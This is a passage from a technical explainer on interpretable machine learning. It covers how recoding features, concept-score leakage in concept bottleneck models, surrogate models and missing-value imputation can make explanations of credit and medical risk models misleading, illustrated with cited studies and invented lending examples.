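where $u$ is a weighted sum. The weight for age is −0.2201 per decade, so a reader will conclude that older patients have a lower risk. But eGFR has a weight of −0.5567 per 5 units, and laboratories calculate it from a blood test for creatinine, with a formula that also includes age. In the 2009 version of that formula, which *Impact of Different Glomerular Filtration Rate Equations on Metformin Eligibility* reproduces, eGFR is proportional to $0.993^{\text{age}}$. For a patient with an eGFR of 36, ten more years with the same blood test lower it by about 2.4. The total effect of the decade on $u$ is then

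$$-0.2201 + \frac{-0.5567}{5} \times (-2.44) \approx -0.22 + 0.27 = +0.05$$

A man of 60 with an eGFR of 36 and a urine ratio of 170 mg/g has a risk of 8.9%. At 70, his risk would be 7.2% with the same eGFR but 9.3% with the same blood test result, because eGFR is calculated partly from age. Whether risk rises or falls with age for a given blood test result depends on the patient and on the equation's weights. The direct effect of age and its effect through eGFR cancel at an eGFR of about 29, and below that the risk falls with age. *Recalibrating the kidney failure risk equation for a Mediterranean European population* refitted the equation, and one of its versions has an age weight of −0.6739, which is large enough that this man's risk would fall with age.

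Both comparisons are legitimate. A doctor who treats eGFR as a measurement of kidney function will want to hold it constant. Someone asking how the entries in the file affected the result should hold creatinine constant, because that is what the laboratory measured.

A formula can also bring in an input that the model doesn't list. The 2009 eGFR formula multiplies the result by 1.159 if the patient is Black. *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* explains that earlier studies had found higher average creatinine in Black participants at the same measured kidney function, and that a 2021 version dropped race. *Similar predictive performance and clinical utility of the Kidney Failure Risk Equation* describes the older formulas as those currently recommended in Europe. If a laboratory applied the race factor to the 60-year-old man, his eGFR would be 41.7 and his risk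 4.8%, within the consensus paper's reference range of under 5%. A reader checking the risk equation would not find race in it.

### How far SHAP values move

Hwang and colleagues measured how much recoding changes SHAP explanations, using 2018 census survey data for Virginia. They used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees into a model far too large to read, to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars (ACS Income; 46,144 people, 8 features) and whether a person has public health insurance (ACS Public Coverage; 25,524 people, 16 features).

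In the first set of experiments, they recoded a feature and trained a new model each time. When they binned age in the income data, its importance moved by as many as 20 rank positions for some people. Where age had ranked first, it often fell by 3 to 5 positions. The data has only 8 features, so a shift of 20 is possible only if the ranking counts every one-hot column separately, which makes the change look larger than it is. When they reduced race to one group against the rest, its average SHAP value fell whichever group they singled out. A model that receives only age bands may really rely less on age, so these results don't show that any explanation was wrong.

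In the second set, they trained the model once on the original data, kept it fixed, and recoded only the inputs to the explanation. For one person in the income data, binning age into 12 equal intervals cut its SHAP value from 0.99 to 0.37 and moved age from first to fifth in importance. On the insurance task, merging White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero, and in 98% of cases the SHAP values still added up to the original outcome. A company could exploit such recoding to make a model appear to hardly use a protected characteristic.

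More than the explanation changed in these runs. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) shows that, for the common version of SHAP he tested, explaining a fixed model through a binning step is mathematically identical to explaining that model directly for a different person, against a different comparison group. With three equal-width bins in his data, binning sets the age of everyone under 41.3 to 29.2, so the explanation for a 40-year-old actually describes someone aged about 29.

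Patel trained a random forest (another large collection of trees) on older US census data and explained its predictions for 120 people, with age binned in six ways. SHAP involves random sampling, so he first measured how much its values change between runs. The changes from binning were 2.4 to 59 times larger. Depending on the binning, 45% to 94% of people had a large change in the SHAP value for age while their predicted class stayed the same. But the ranking of features was almost unaffected, and the typical person's top three features were the same with every binning. He counted each categorical feature once instead of splitting it into columns, which may partly explain why his rankings were much steadier than those of Hwang and colleagues. He also ran a small comparison with a retrained forest, where the typical change was about twice as large as in the fixed model with the same number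 of bins.

### What carries over to readable models

Neither study tested an interpretable model, so we can't assume their numbers apply to points scores or GAMs. The retraining result should still hold qualitatively, because any model fitted to different features can end up with different weights. Larsson and Wallin's lasso experiments confirm this directly for scaling.

The fixed-model result is weaker for additive models. In XGBoost, the effect of age can depend on other features, so a change in age can change the contributions attributed to all of them. In a GAM without pair terms, entering an age of 29 instead of 40 changes only the contribution of age, and the total score changes by the same amount. Anyone who compares the score in the explanation with the score used for the decision will notice the difference.

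Readable models also have the advantage of showing some recodings. "Age 60 or over" shows where the bin begins, and an item for "White or Black" would show the merge. But they don't show the formula behind eGFR, the scaling used before a lasso, or an unnamed reference category.

### Features for people rather than models

Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, argue that models are "only as interpretable as their features". Their main case is a lasso model with more than 400 features that helps social workers decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. Lasso models are a readable type, and people had chosen all the features by hand, yet in user studies the features caused most of the confusion and distrust. The social workers struggled with one-hot wording such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE", and preferred plain statements such as "the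 child has no siblings". They relied on age bands that matched child development, such as infant and toddler, which Zytek and colleagues contrast with bands chosen for statistical convenience.

Their remedy is to reverse some of the preparation before showing an explanation, by restoring the original units, turning yes-or-no columns back into one category and undoing square roots. They note that many machine-learning libraries lack functions for these steps. Zytek, Wang and colleagues (2023) later built Pyreal, a system that converts data and explanations between the features the model needs and those people can use. They report that it produced more useful explanations than existing systems.

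Reversing the preparation is exact for a change of units in a linear model, but it can go wrong for SHAP values. According to a blog post from the Netherlands eScience Center, the SHAP values of preprocessed features generally don't represent the importance of the original ones, though there are exceptions for simple rescaling in some variants. A common mistake is to add up the values of one-hot columns. Hwang and colleagues did this to get a total for race, but *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) shows that the sum generally differs from the value obtained by treating the columns as a single feature, and *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls the summing method a "common misconception".

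Suppose there are two groups, and a prediction rises by 60 points only when both a person's group and income are known. If group is one feature, it and income get 30 points each. If software splits group into two columns, "is A" and "is B", either column is enough to reveal the group. Income then completes the pair in four of the six orders in which the three features can be revealed, so it gets 40 points and the columns get 10 each. The columns total 20 points, so the encoding alone has cut the importance of group by a third.

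Better wording also doesn't restore information that a recoding removed. If a screen shows "age 37" beside the points for the band from 35 to 44, the reader may well think that 38 would have counted differently. Zytek and colleagues have a stricter standard for cases where this matters. They call a feature trackable if users can trace it to the raw data, and simulatable if users can also recompute it. "Test grade over time" is trackable but not simulatable, because it could mean the slope of a trend line or the gap between the latest grade and the average. For eGFR to be simulatable, a kidney patient's report would have to show the creatinine result and the eGFR formula next to the risk. A careful reader could then see that age enters the calculation twice.

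## Interpretable models that rest on opaque ones

The recodings described so far were formulas that anyone could calculate by hand. But data preparation can also include a neural network or another complex model, whose output becomes a feature in a points score or a decision tree. People can still read the final model, but not the part of the pipeline that does much of the computation. A complex model can also supply the examples a simple model learns from, or make decisions that people then explain with a simple model.

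### A vendor's index in a points score

Suppose that a lender uses this invented score and refuses a loan at 5 points.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Vendor's risk index above 600 | 5 |
| Debt above 35% of income | 2 |
| Missed payment in the past year | 1 |

The vendor calculates the index from the applicant's credit history with a secret model. One applicant has an index of 640, little debt and one missed payment, for a score of 6 out of 8 points. The lender can truthfully say that 5 points are for the index and 1 is for the missed payment, but it cannot use the score to explain why the index is 640. If the vendor provides a post-hoc explanation, Rudin's objections to such explanations apply to the largest item in a score that looked interpretable.

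The points also hide how little the rest of the score does. An applicant without a high index can get 3 points at most, and one with a high index already has 5. So the lender refuses exactly the people whose index is above 600, and the items for debt and missed payments never change a decision. (At a cut-off of 6 they would matter, because a high index would need one of them to produce a refusal.)

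The missed payment may still have caused this refusal, because it is also in the history that the vendor uses. Suppose the missed payment raised the index from 580 to 640. A reader who subtracts its 1 point gets a total of 5, which is still a refusal, and concludes that the payment made no difference. But with a clean history the index would have been 580 and the total 0, so the applicant would have received the loan. Finding this out would require running the vendor's model on an altered history, which the lender can't do. The vendor can also retrain its model, after which the same history may produce a different index while the lender's score stays the same.

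A score that uses an embedding has the same problem. The embedding's coordinates don't even have names, as in Sokol and Vogt's example, so an applicant wouldn't know what to ask about.

### Concept bottleneck models

One response is to use a concept bottleneck model, in which a network turns the raw input into scores for named concepts and a second model makes the prediction from those scores. Given a photo of a bird, the network might output 0.9 for "curved beak" and 0.1 for "red wing", and a linear model or a decision tree would then pick the species. If an expert can see that the beak is straight, they can change the 0.9 to 0 and let the second model recalculate, which researchers call an intervention.

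Developers can train the two parts in different ways. In independent training, the final model learns from concept labels that people recorded. In sequential training, the network learns the concepts first, and the final model then learns from the network's scores. In joint training, both parts learn at once, so the network also adjusts its concept scores to improve the final prediction. The scores are usually decimals, but developers can round them to yes or no.

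When concept scores are decimals, they can carry information that isn't part of the concept, a problem called leakage. Suppose a network scores handwritten digits for "is a 4", and none of the digits is a 4. It might give most even digits about 0.08 and most odd digits about 0.02. Both scores mean "almost certainly not a 4", but a final model could use the rule "above 0.05" to separate even from odd. A person reading that rule would think it had something to do with fours.

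In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) took equal numbers of odd and even digits, removed every 4 and 5, and used "is a 4" and "is a 5" as the only concepts. The true answers were therefore always no, and a model given only those answers would get 50% right. They first trained the concept network without any information about odd and even, then trained a second model to predict odd or even from its two scores. The second model got 69% right because the "is a 4" score, for example, depends on how far an image lies from the network's boundary between "4" and "not 4", so it also contains information about where the image lies among the others. That score had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction of variation in the images, and that direction alone predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy.

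Another of their experiments shows what happens when a relevant concept is missing. They generated data with three unrelated yes-or-no concepts, where the correct label was yes if at least two of the three held. They then trained a network and a final model jointly on only two of the concepts. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Given the true values of two concepts, nobody can do better than 0.875. If both hold, the label is certainly yes, and if neither holds, it is certainly no. If only one holds, the label depends entirely on the missing concept. Half the positive cases and half the negative cases are of this last kind, so a quarter of all pairs are ties, and

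$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 0.875$$

The jointly trained model reached 0.999. Its score for each of the two named concepts also predicted the third, with an AUC of about 0.75. Across these experiments, the final models made one concept look more important than it was. Mahinpei and colleagues give a medical example. Even if a model's score for "increased tremors" predicts Parkinson's disease well, tremors and Parkinson's may not be strongly related in the data.

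The digit experiment showed that the scores contain extra information, but its final model was a small neural network, so it did not show that a readable model would use that information. In *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024) used decision trees as final models. They worked with the CUB bird photos, the standard test for these models, which has 11,788 images of 200 species. To imitate an incomplete list of concepts, they kept 45 of the usual 112. A tree that received yes-or-no concepts identified 46.5% of the birds correctly, and one that received decimal scores identified 55.6%. The concept network was equally accurate in both cases (94.8%), so the 9 extra percentage points came from the decimal scores.

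In one of Ragkousis and Parbhoo's examples, the yes-or-no concepts couldn't separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers. When Ragkousis and Parbhoo added the network's probabilities for each concept, the tree separated the two species by whether the probability of a solid breast pattern was below 70%. A bird at 65% probably has a solid breast, but the tree puts it with the red-bellied woodpeckers, which mostly score lower. Ragkousis and Parbhoo consider this rule meaningful, and it may be, if the network gives red-bellied woodpeckers lower probabilities because their breasts really do look different. But the network may be responding to something else about the birds, and the tree would look the same in either case.

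### Equal accuracy with different leakage

Ordinary test results don't reveal leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compared two models on a dataset of computer-generated shapes. Their training differed only in how much weight it gave to getting the concepts right. Both models had perfect accuracy on the concepts and the final task. But when the researchers replaced the concept scores with the true concept values, one model did as well as possible, while the other's accuracy was 67 percentage points below that of a final model trained on the true values. The second model had learned to rely on something in the scores other than the concepts they were named after.

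To measure this directly, Parisini and colleagues define a leakage score for each concept:

$$L_i = \frac{\max\{I(s_i, y) - I(c_i, y),\ 0\}}{H(y)}$$

Here $s_i$ is the network's score for concept $i$, $c_i$ is its true value and $y$ is the label. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and $H(y)$ is the initial uncertainty about the label. In the digit experiment, the true value of "is a 4" never varies, so $I(c_i, y)$ is zero and all the information the score carries about whether a digit is odd or even counts as leakage. A second measure quantifies leakage in the information that concept scores carry about each other. On eight datasets, the first measure correlated at between 0.49 and 0.84 with the accuracy lost when true concept values replaced the scores.

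Parisini and colleagues also looked for causes of leakage. When they removed some of the relevant concepts, leakage increased in 14 of 15 combinations of dataset and training setting. Their example is a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumor grade. If the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, training may encode that information in the score for tumor grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also change the information about spread that the model uses.

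A final model that is too simple can also cause leakage. When the label depended on the concepts in a way that a linear model couldn't represent, using a linear final model increased leakage in 7 of 9 combinations, because the network compensated by distorting the concept scores. A developer who replaces a complicated final model with a short list of weights may therefore make the final model easier to read but the concept scores less meaningful.

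### Concepts that are not visible in the picture

A concept score can also be right for the wrong reason. In the usual version of the bird data, all photos of a species have the same concept labels, which researchers assign by majority vote. If most photos of a species show a striped wing, every photo of that species is labeled "striped wing", even one in which a branch hides the wing. A network can therefore predict every concept label correctly by recognizing the species, without using the part of the image that shows the wing.

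Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that these labels match what annotators recorded for the individual photos only about 82% of the time. A network that predicted only what is visible would therefore score about 82% on concept accuracy, but the standard models they tested scored about 95%. They also trained several kinds of classifier on the annotators' own records, and the best identified 37.5% of species correctly, while published accuracies for concept models are commonly over 70%. This comparison is rough, because a single annotator described each photo, often with mistakes, and yes-or-no records can't capture the degrees of a feature that a picture can show.

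To find where the extra accuracy came from, they limited how much of the picture the network could use for each concept score, then measured how well a linear model could identify the species from the scores alone. The linear model's accuracy was 72% when the network could use the whole bird, but 43% when each score had to come from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in the scores had come from outside the patch. Some of the drop may have another cause, since the network with small patches was also worse at recognizing concepts (90.4% against 95.8%).

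Small patches show exactly where the evidence for a concept is. The deciding patch was near the correct part of the bird in 80% of the cases tested for concepts about the head, but in only 18% for concepts about the body. The network was mostly using the head, which is good evidence of the species, to predict concepts about bodies, wings and tails. With labels for individual photos, the figures were 59% for the head and 46% for the body. So the explanation "the model chose this species because of its striped wing" could accurately describe the final model even though the evidence was on the bird's head.

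The gap is larger in concept embedding models, which represent each concept as a list of numbers. The user sees one score per concept, but the final model uses the lists to make its prediction. When Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to, the displayed score fell by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. Parisini and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which developers removed up to 90% of the concepts from such a model and its accuracy on the birds stayed essentially the same.

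### Rounding and other remedies

The obvious remedy is to round the scores to yes or no. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models (2022)* tested this on artificial data in which the concepts gave no information about the label. The model was highly accurate with decimal scores, which could only be due to leakage. When the scores were rounded, its accuracy dropped to about 50%, as it should.

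Rounding concept scores to yes or no removes the extra information in the decimals, but it doesn't help when the network bases its yes or no on the wrong evidence. In the whole-bird version of Saralajew and colleagues' experiment, rounding left species accuracy at about 72%, because a network that has recognized the species can choose its yes-or-no answers to match. Mahinpei and colleagues also found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together capture a good deal about the images. Rounding is a reasonable precaution, but developers also need concept labels that describe the individual case.

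Ragkousis and Parbhoo propose a compromise. They grow a tree on yes-or-no concepts, then allow decimals only at the ends of branches where those concepts can't separate the cases any further. A reader can see which branches depend on decimals and how much information the decimals add. On the birds, this tree was 47.4% accurate, less than a point better than the tree without decimals and 8 points worse than the one that used them everywhere. On hospital data, where the task was to predict which intensive-care patients would die, the three trees were between 81.7% and 83.1% accurate, so confining the leakage lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points.

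Before building a concept model, Parisini and colleagues recommend training classifiers of increasing complexity on the true concepts. If none is accurate enough, the list of concepts is incomplete, and a concept model will either perform badly or leak. They also advise measuring leakage during development. But a low measurement isn't enough by itself. *Measuring What Matters (2026)* reports the leakage of four kinds of concept model, each trained once. The kind with by far the lowest leakage predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. Its concept scores contained no hidden information because the model didn't use them to predict the label.

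### Whether leakage is always a fault

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses only those concepts will be inaccurate, and few people will accept that for the sake of a clean explanation. On the bird data, a model without leakage identified 47.6% of species using 22 concepts. A hybrid model, which also used 500 unnamed numbers, identified 73.3%.

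The hybrid also seemed to use the concepts sensibly. The hybrid and the leak-free model both had linear final models, so Espinosa Zarlenga could compare the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the two shared 4.31 of the five, about as many as two versions of the leak-free model shared (4.45). Without an extra training objective that rewards accuracy when all concepts have their true values, the overlap was 2.01.

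These results are good evidence that the named concepts kept their roles, but they don't show that the concepts account for the predictions. In a linear model, 500 small contributions can outweigh five large ones, and the 26-point gain in accuracy means that many predictions must have depended on information beyond the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanations are partial but replies that they are still useful. That reply is fair for the hybrid, as long as users know about the 500 numbers, because an explanation that lists the concepts and acknowledges an unnamed remainder is incomplete but true. The reply is weaker as a defense of leakage inside a named score. If the number beside "solid breast pattern" partly reflects the shape of the head, the name is wrong, and the user can't know that something is missing.

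Part of the case for tolerating leakage is that experts can still correct the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga proposed two conditions under which leakage should be benign. Roughly, the unnamed numbers should contain everything relevant that the concepts lack, and the information about each concept should stay in its own score. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, have since proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) that a correction can make predictions worse even when the second condition holds exactly and the first holds arbitrarily closely. The final model learned to predict from the concept scores and unnamed numbers that the network usually produces together, including its usual mistakes, and a correction changes only the scores.

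They also tested how often this happens on the bird data, using 80 different lists of 50 concepts and correcting the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. For models with Espinosa Zarlenga's training objective, the average error rose above its uncorrected level at some point in 91.2% of these sequences. When they added a penalty for corrections that increase the error, the figure fell to 51.4%. The increases were small, and the penalty reduced the average worst case by a further 93%. Still, an expert with limited time will correct two or three of the 50 concepts, and the explanation gives them good reason to expect each correction to help.

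### Simple models trained on complex ones

A developer can also train a small tree on the outputs of a network instead of on recorded outcomes, which is known as distillation. Sokol and Vogt call an explanation endogenous if it comes directly from the predictive model and uses the same features, and exogenous if it relies on a separate model or a different representation of the data. They regard only endogenous explanations as guaranteed to be true of the model. The tree's rules can therefore be an endogenous explanation if the tree makes the decisions, but the same rules are an exogenous explanation if the network makes them.

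If a tree trained on the network's ratings makes the lending decisions, its explanations describe those decisions correctly. Suppose it refuses anyone who moved house in the past year. If an applicant who moved would otherwise have received the loan, the stated reason is correct, because changing that entry in the record would change the decision. But the rule may exist only because of the network. In an invented example, 1,000 of the lender's past customers had recently moved, and 50 of them defaulted, the same share as among everyone else, but the network rated 700 of the 1,000 as high risk. A tree trained on those ratings can easily end up with a rule against people who have moved, while a tree trained on the repayment records would have no basis for one. An applicant who asks why the rule exists would have to be told that a model nobody can read rated such people as risky. The lender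 could check for this by training a second tree on the repayment records and seeing whether the rule is still there.

If the network keeps making the decisions, the tree is only a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the network's outputs. Suppose the network refuses everyone who moved in the past year, and the surrogate has the rule "refuse if the bank account is less than a year old". Among 100 invented applicants, the two features mostly go together:

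| | Account under a year old | Older account |
|---|---|---|
| Moved in the past year (network refuses) | 17 | 3 |
| Did not move (network grants) | 2 | 78 |

The surrogate agrees with the network on 17 refusals and 78 loans, or 95% of applicants, and gives the wrong outcome for the other 5. Errors are more common among the refused applicants, who most need an explanation: the surrogate is wrong about 3 of those 20, or 15%. A surrogate that granted every loan would still agree with the network 80% of the time. The lender can find the disagreements by comparing the two outputs.

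Errors in the explanations for the 17 applicants whom both models refuse are harder to spot, because the surrogate predicts the right outcome but gives the wrong reason. If an analyst changed the account ages in their records to five years, the network would still refuse all 17, because it never used account age. Higher agreement wouldn't solve this. If everyone who had moved had a new account and nobody else did, the two models would agree about all 100 applicants, and every stated reason for a refusal would still be false. For the same reason, a surrogate can make an unfair system look fair. To check a surrogate's reasons, someone has to change the records and run the network itself.

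## Missing values, selected records and substitute targets

A tree trained on a network's ratings can learn a rule that the real outcomes don't support, and so can a model trained on ordinary records. Every weight or curve in a model summarizes the data that the learning algorithm received, so its meaning depends partly on how people filled the gaps in those data, which records they included and which outcome they chose to predict.

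### Blanks filled with the average

Statisticians distinguish three ways values go missing. A value is missing completely at random if it is equally likely to be missing for everyone. It is missing at random if that chance depends only on recorded information, and missing not at random if the chance also depends on unrecorded information, such as the missing value itself. The last kind is common in medicine, because doctors often skip a test when they expect a normal result.

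Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, show how filling in missing values with an average affects a GAM that predicts deaths in intensive care. One feature is the P/F ratio, which measures how well a patient's lungs pass oxygen into the blood. A ratio near 1,000 is healthy and a low one is dangerous. Clinicians can make a rough check by pinching a fingertip and watching how fast the color returns. If it returns quickly, they don't measure the ratio. As a result, the ratio was missing for 60% of the patients, and the dataset used the average of the others, 323.6, instead. The model's curve for predicted risk falls as the ratio rises, as expected, but it also has a deep dip at about 323, because most of the patients at that point are healthy people whose ratio nobody measured.

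A patient with a measured ratio of 323 is at elevated risk, but the model predicts low risk. A doctor who describes the model correctly from its curve will therefore misjudge that patient's risk. The dip in the curve hardly affects the model's accuracy because the prediction is right for the 60% of patients who weren't tested. Redrawing the curve can't fix the problem, since untested patients and those with a measured ratio of 323 share the same point. Chen and colleagues recommend giving missing values a separate value, such as −1.

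In one pneumonia dataset, heart rate was blank for 91% of patients. These blanks were coded as zero, and no patient had a recorded rate between 38 and 125. The model added 0.22 to the risk score across that normal range and subtracted 0.04 at zero. Taken literally, these scores mean that a patient with no heartbeat is safer than one with a healthy pulse. The predictions are still good as long as hospitals leave normal rates blank, but they go wrong at a hospital that records a normal rate such as 80. Previous users of the data had not noticed the problem.

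Points scores usually have no special rule for blanks, so a blank earns no points. As *Simple Imputation Rules for Prediction with Missing Data* (2021) notes, leaving a missing feature out of a linear model is equivalent to filling in a zero. If a score has an item for missed payments, a blank counts as a clean record, which is as much a guess as the 1 that the software filled in for the loan applicant.

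### A flag for missing income

The usual alternative is to add a flag, a yes-or-no feature that is 1 when a value is missing. Developers normally still replace the missing value with the average, but the model can now give missingness its own weight. Van Ness, Halpin-Gregorio and colleagues (2022) derived this weight for linear regression in *The Missing Indicator Method*. In simple cases, it equals the average outcome among people with a missing value minus the average outcome among everyone else.

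In an invented example, a lender asks for a payslip as proof of income. Of its 1,000 past customers, 200 were self-employed, and 180 of them left the income field blank. So did 20 of the 800 employees. The self-employed defaulted at a rate of 15% and employees at 5%, whether or not they stated an income, and average income was the same in every group. Of the 200 customers who left the field blank, 28 (14%) defaulted, compared with 42 (5.25%) of the other 800. The table shows the default risk that three linear models would predict.

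| Features in the model | Blank income | Average income on record |
|---|---|---|
| Income, with blanks set to the average | 7% | 7% |
| The same, plus a flag | 14% | 5.25% |
| The same, plus a flag and self-employment | 15% if self-employed, 5% if not | 15% if self-employed, 5% if not |

The first model treats a blank as an average income, so it predicts the overall default rate for both. In the second model, the flag has a weight of 8.75 percentage points. The lender can truthfully tell an applicant that not stating an income raised their predicted risk by that much, and changing the record would confirm it, because entering an average income would remove the 8.75 points. But the applicant will probably conclude that people who hide their income are bad at repaying loans. The data don't support that, since blanks made no difference among employees or among the self-employed. The flag is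 a proxy for self-employment, and its weight drops to zero in the third model. In the second model, an employee who forgot the payslip gets a predicted default risk of 14%, nearly three times the rate for employees.

The flag's meaning also depends on the application form. If the lender starts to accept tax returns, most self-employed applicants will state an income, and the 8.75 points will apply to whoever still leaves the field blank. *AICO* (2025), a paper on testing which features matter to a model, distinguishes a feature's importance in the data as recorded from its importance if nothing were missing. The first may be more relevant when the pattern of missing values will stay the same after deployment, and a flag's weight is useful only under that condition.

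Gaps in real data can be just as systematic. Chen and colleagues trained models to predict which intensive-care patients lacked a given measurement, and the models predicted missing sodium values almost perfectly. The best predictor was whether the patient had a bilirubin result, because the blood panel that includes bilirubin always includes sodium. A flag for missing sodium would therefore largely record which blood tests a doctor had ordered.

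### Gaps at random

Even gaps that are pure chance can change what the weights mean. Suppose that default depends on debt and not at all on spending, but that debt and spending have a correlation of $\rho$. With complete data, and both features scaled to the same spread, a linear model gives debt a weight of 1 and spending a weight of 0. If a share $m$ of the debt values then goes missing completely at random, and the developer fills in the average, the weights become

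$$w_{\text{debt}} = \frac{1-\rho^2}{1-(1-m)\rho^2} \qquad w_{\text{spending}} = \frac{m\rho}{1-(1-m)\rho^2}$$

When half the debts are missing and the correlation between debt and spending is 0.8, debt has a weight of 0.53 and spending 0.59. Spending now looks more important than debt because it is the only clue to debt when the debt field is blank. The model applies the spending weight to every applicant, including those whose debt is on record.

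A flag doesn't help here. Van Ness and colleagues prove that when gaps are completely random and carry no information about the outcome, adding flags leaves the other weights unchanged. *Missing Data and Prediction* (2017) warns that the simple flag method gives biased weights even in this case. *The Missing Covariate Indicator Method is Nearly Valid Almost Always* (2021), an epidemiology paper, is much less critical and describes the method as biased under extreme conditions. Both may be right, since the formula gives spending a weight of only 0.03 when 10% of the debts are missing and the correlation is 0.3. Epidemiologists also use flags mainly for background variables, whose weights they don't need to interpret, whereas someone explaining a credit score has to interpret every weight.

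### Blanks filled by prediction

More elaborate methods estimate each missing value from the rest of the record. MissForest, for example, repeatedly trains random forests to predict each incomplete feature from the others. Chen and colleagues tried it on the P/F ratio, along with a method that copies values from similar patients. The missing ratios were probably near 1,000, but both methods filled in much lower values, presumably because they could learn only from patients doctors had chosen to test. This lowered the predicted risk for patients who really had poor ratios, anywhere from 0 to 800, whereas filling in the average had affected only those near 323. The resulting curve is wrong for more patients and has no obvious dip to alert a reader.

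Predicted values also change what a curve describes. McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Generalized Additive Models for Datasets with Missing Values*, give the example of software that estimates a missing third feature as $z_1 + 2z_2$. Suppose that a linear model simply adds up the three features, each with a weight of 1. For a person whose third value is missing, the model computes

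$$z_1 + z_2 + (z_1 + 2z_2) = 2z_1 + 3z_2$$

The first feature therefore counts double and the second triple, while anyone who reads the model sees three equal weights. The contribution listed for the third feature is actually an additional contribution from the other two. In a GAM, the third curve becomes a function of two features for people whose third value is estimated, so showing it takes a three-dimensional plot. If the software uses more features for its estimate, nobody can plot the function.

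McTavish, Rudin and colleagues propose a GAM that uses flags to mark missing values instead of filling them in. It can also switch to a different curve for one feature when another is missing. This allows many possible terms. With twenty features, a flag for each, and an adjustment to each feature's curve for every other feature that might be missing, there are 420 candidates, and dividing the features into steps adds more. The method therefore penalizes every term it keeps. They report that its models are about as accurate as those that use imputation, or better, and much shorter than other models with flags.

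Even perfect imputation can make predictions worse. *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (2019) gives an example in which half the values of a feature $X$ are missing by chance, and the average outcome is $X$ for people with a recorded value and $3X$ for people without one. If someone recovers every missing value exactly but keeps no note of which ones were missing, the best possible prediction is $2X$, which is too high for the first group and too low for the second. McTavish and colleagues prove more generally that perfect imputation can lower the best accuracy any model could reach.

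### Experiments on explanations

To measure how imputation affects explanations, researchers usually take complete data, delete some values, fill them in and compare the explanations. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data*, did this with six imputation methods followed by linear regression. In California housing data, latitude had the largest average SHAP value in the model trained on complete data. When a fifth of the values were missing, the area's median income ranked first with all six imputation methods.

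Vo and colleagues found that, at the same rate of missing values, filling in the average led to slightly more accurate predictions than a method called SOFT-IMPUTE (an error of 0.254 against 0.263), but almost twice the error in the SHAP values (0.175 against 0.096). A developer who chose between the two by testing predictions would have picked the one that distorted the explanations more. They also conclude that letting XGBoost handle missing values itself seriously affects explanations, but this is less convincing because they compared XGBoost with a linear regression, and the two would differ even on complete data.

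They also prove that, in a linear regression with one feature, a missing value filled with the feature's average always has a SHAP value of zero, because the prediction then equals the average prediction. An applicant who left income blank could therefore be told that income contributed nothing to the prediction, even if stating their real income would have changed the decision.

Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, tested how often a 95% confidence interval for a feature's importance contains the value expected from complete data when missing values have been filled in. They ran each simulation 1,000 times, with linear models and with XGBoost. Intervals based on filling the gaps once, whether with the average or with MissForest, contained that value far too rarely. With multiple imputation, which fills the gaps several times with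 different plausible values and pools the results, the rate was mostly close to 95%.

They then deleted 40% of the values from a dataset of 1,599 red wines, where alcohol content is the most important predictor of quality. Replacing the missing values with the average drastically reduced alcohol's apparent importance. It also made the confidence intervals narrower than with the complete data, so an analyst would have been more confident in a less accurate estimate. The prediction error rose only from 0.41 to 0.48. In the simulations, MissForest tended to overstate importance instead, possibly because it had used the outcome to fill in the features.

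*ITU-DESC* (2026), which presents a dementia risk score based on the UK Biobank health study, compared the ranking of 38 features when the developers filled missing values at random with the ranking when the model handled them itself. The top six features were the same, and the largest move was from 25th to 34th place. Strong predictors may often stay highly ranked when the method changes. But the study compared average rankings, which can stay the same while the explanations for individual people change.

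### People missing from the records

A developer can avoid imputation by deleting every incomplete record. For the lender that asks for payslips, this would leave 800 customers, of whom 780 are employees. The model's weight for income would then be based almost entirely on employees, although the lender would use it for everyone. Chen and colleagues consider deletion safe only when few values are missing and the gaps are completely random.

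Outcomes can also be missing for whole groups. A lender only learns whether people repay if it lends to them. In another invented example, loan officers lent to all high-income applicants, but to low-income applicants only if they had a strong reference, which nobody entered in the database.

| Applicants | Number | Default rate if they get a loan | Received a loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 1,000 | 8% | Yes |
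| Low income, strong reference | 200 | 5% | Yes |
| Low income, no strong reference | 800 | 25% | No |

If everyone had received a loan, 21% of the low-income applicants would have defaulted, compared with 8% of the others. Among the loans in the lender's records, the figures are 5% and 8%. A points score trained on these records would add risk points for a high income. An explanation that reports this would describe the model and the recorded loans correctly, but it would get the direction of income's effect wrong for new applicants.

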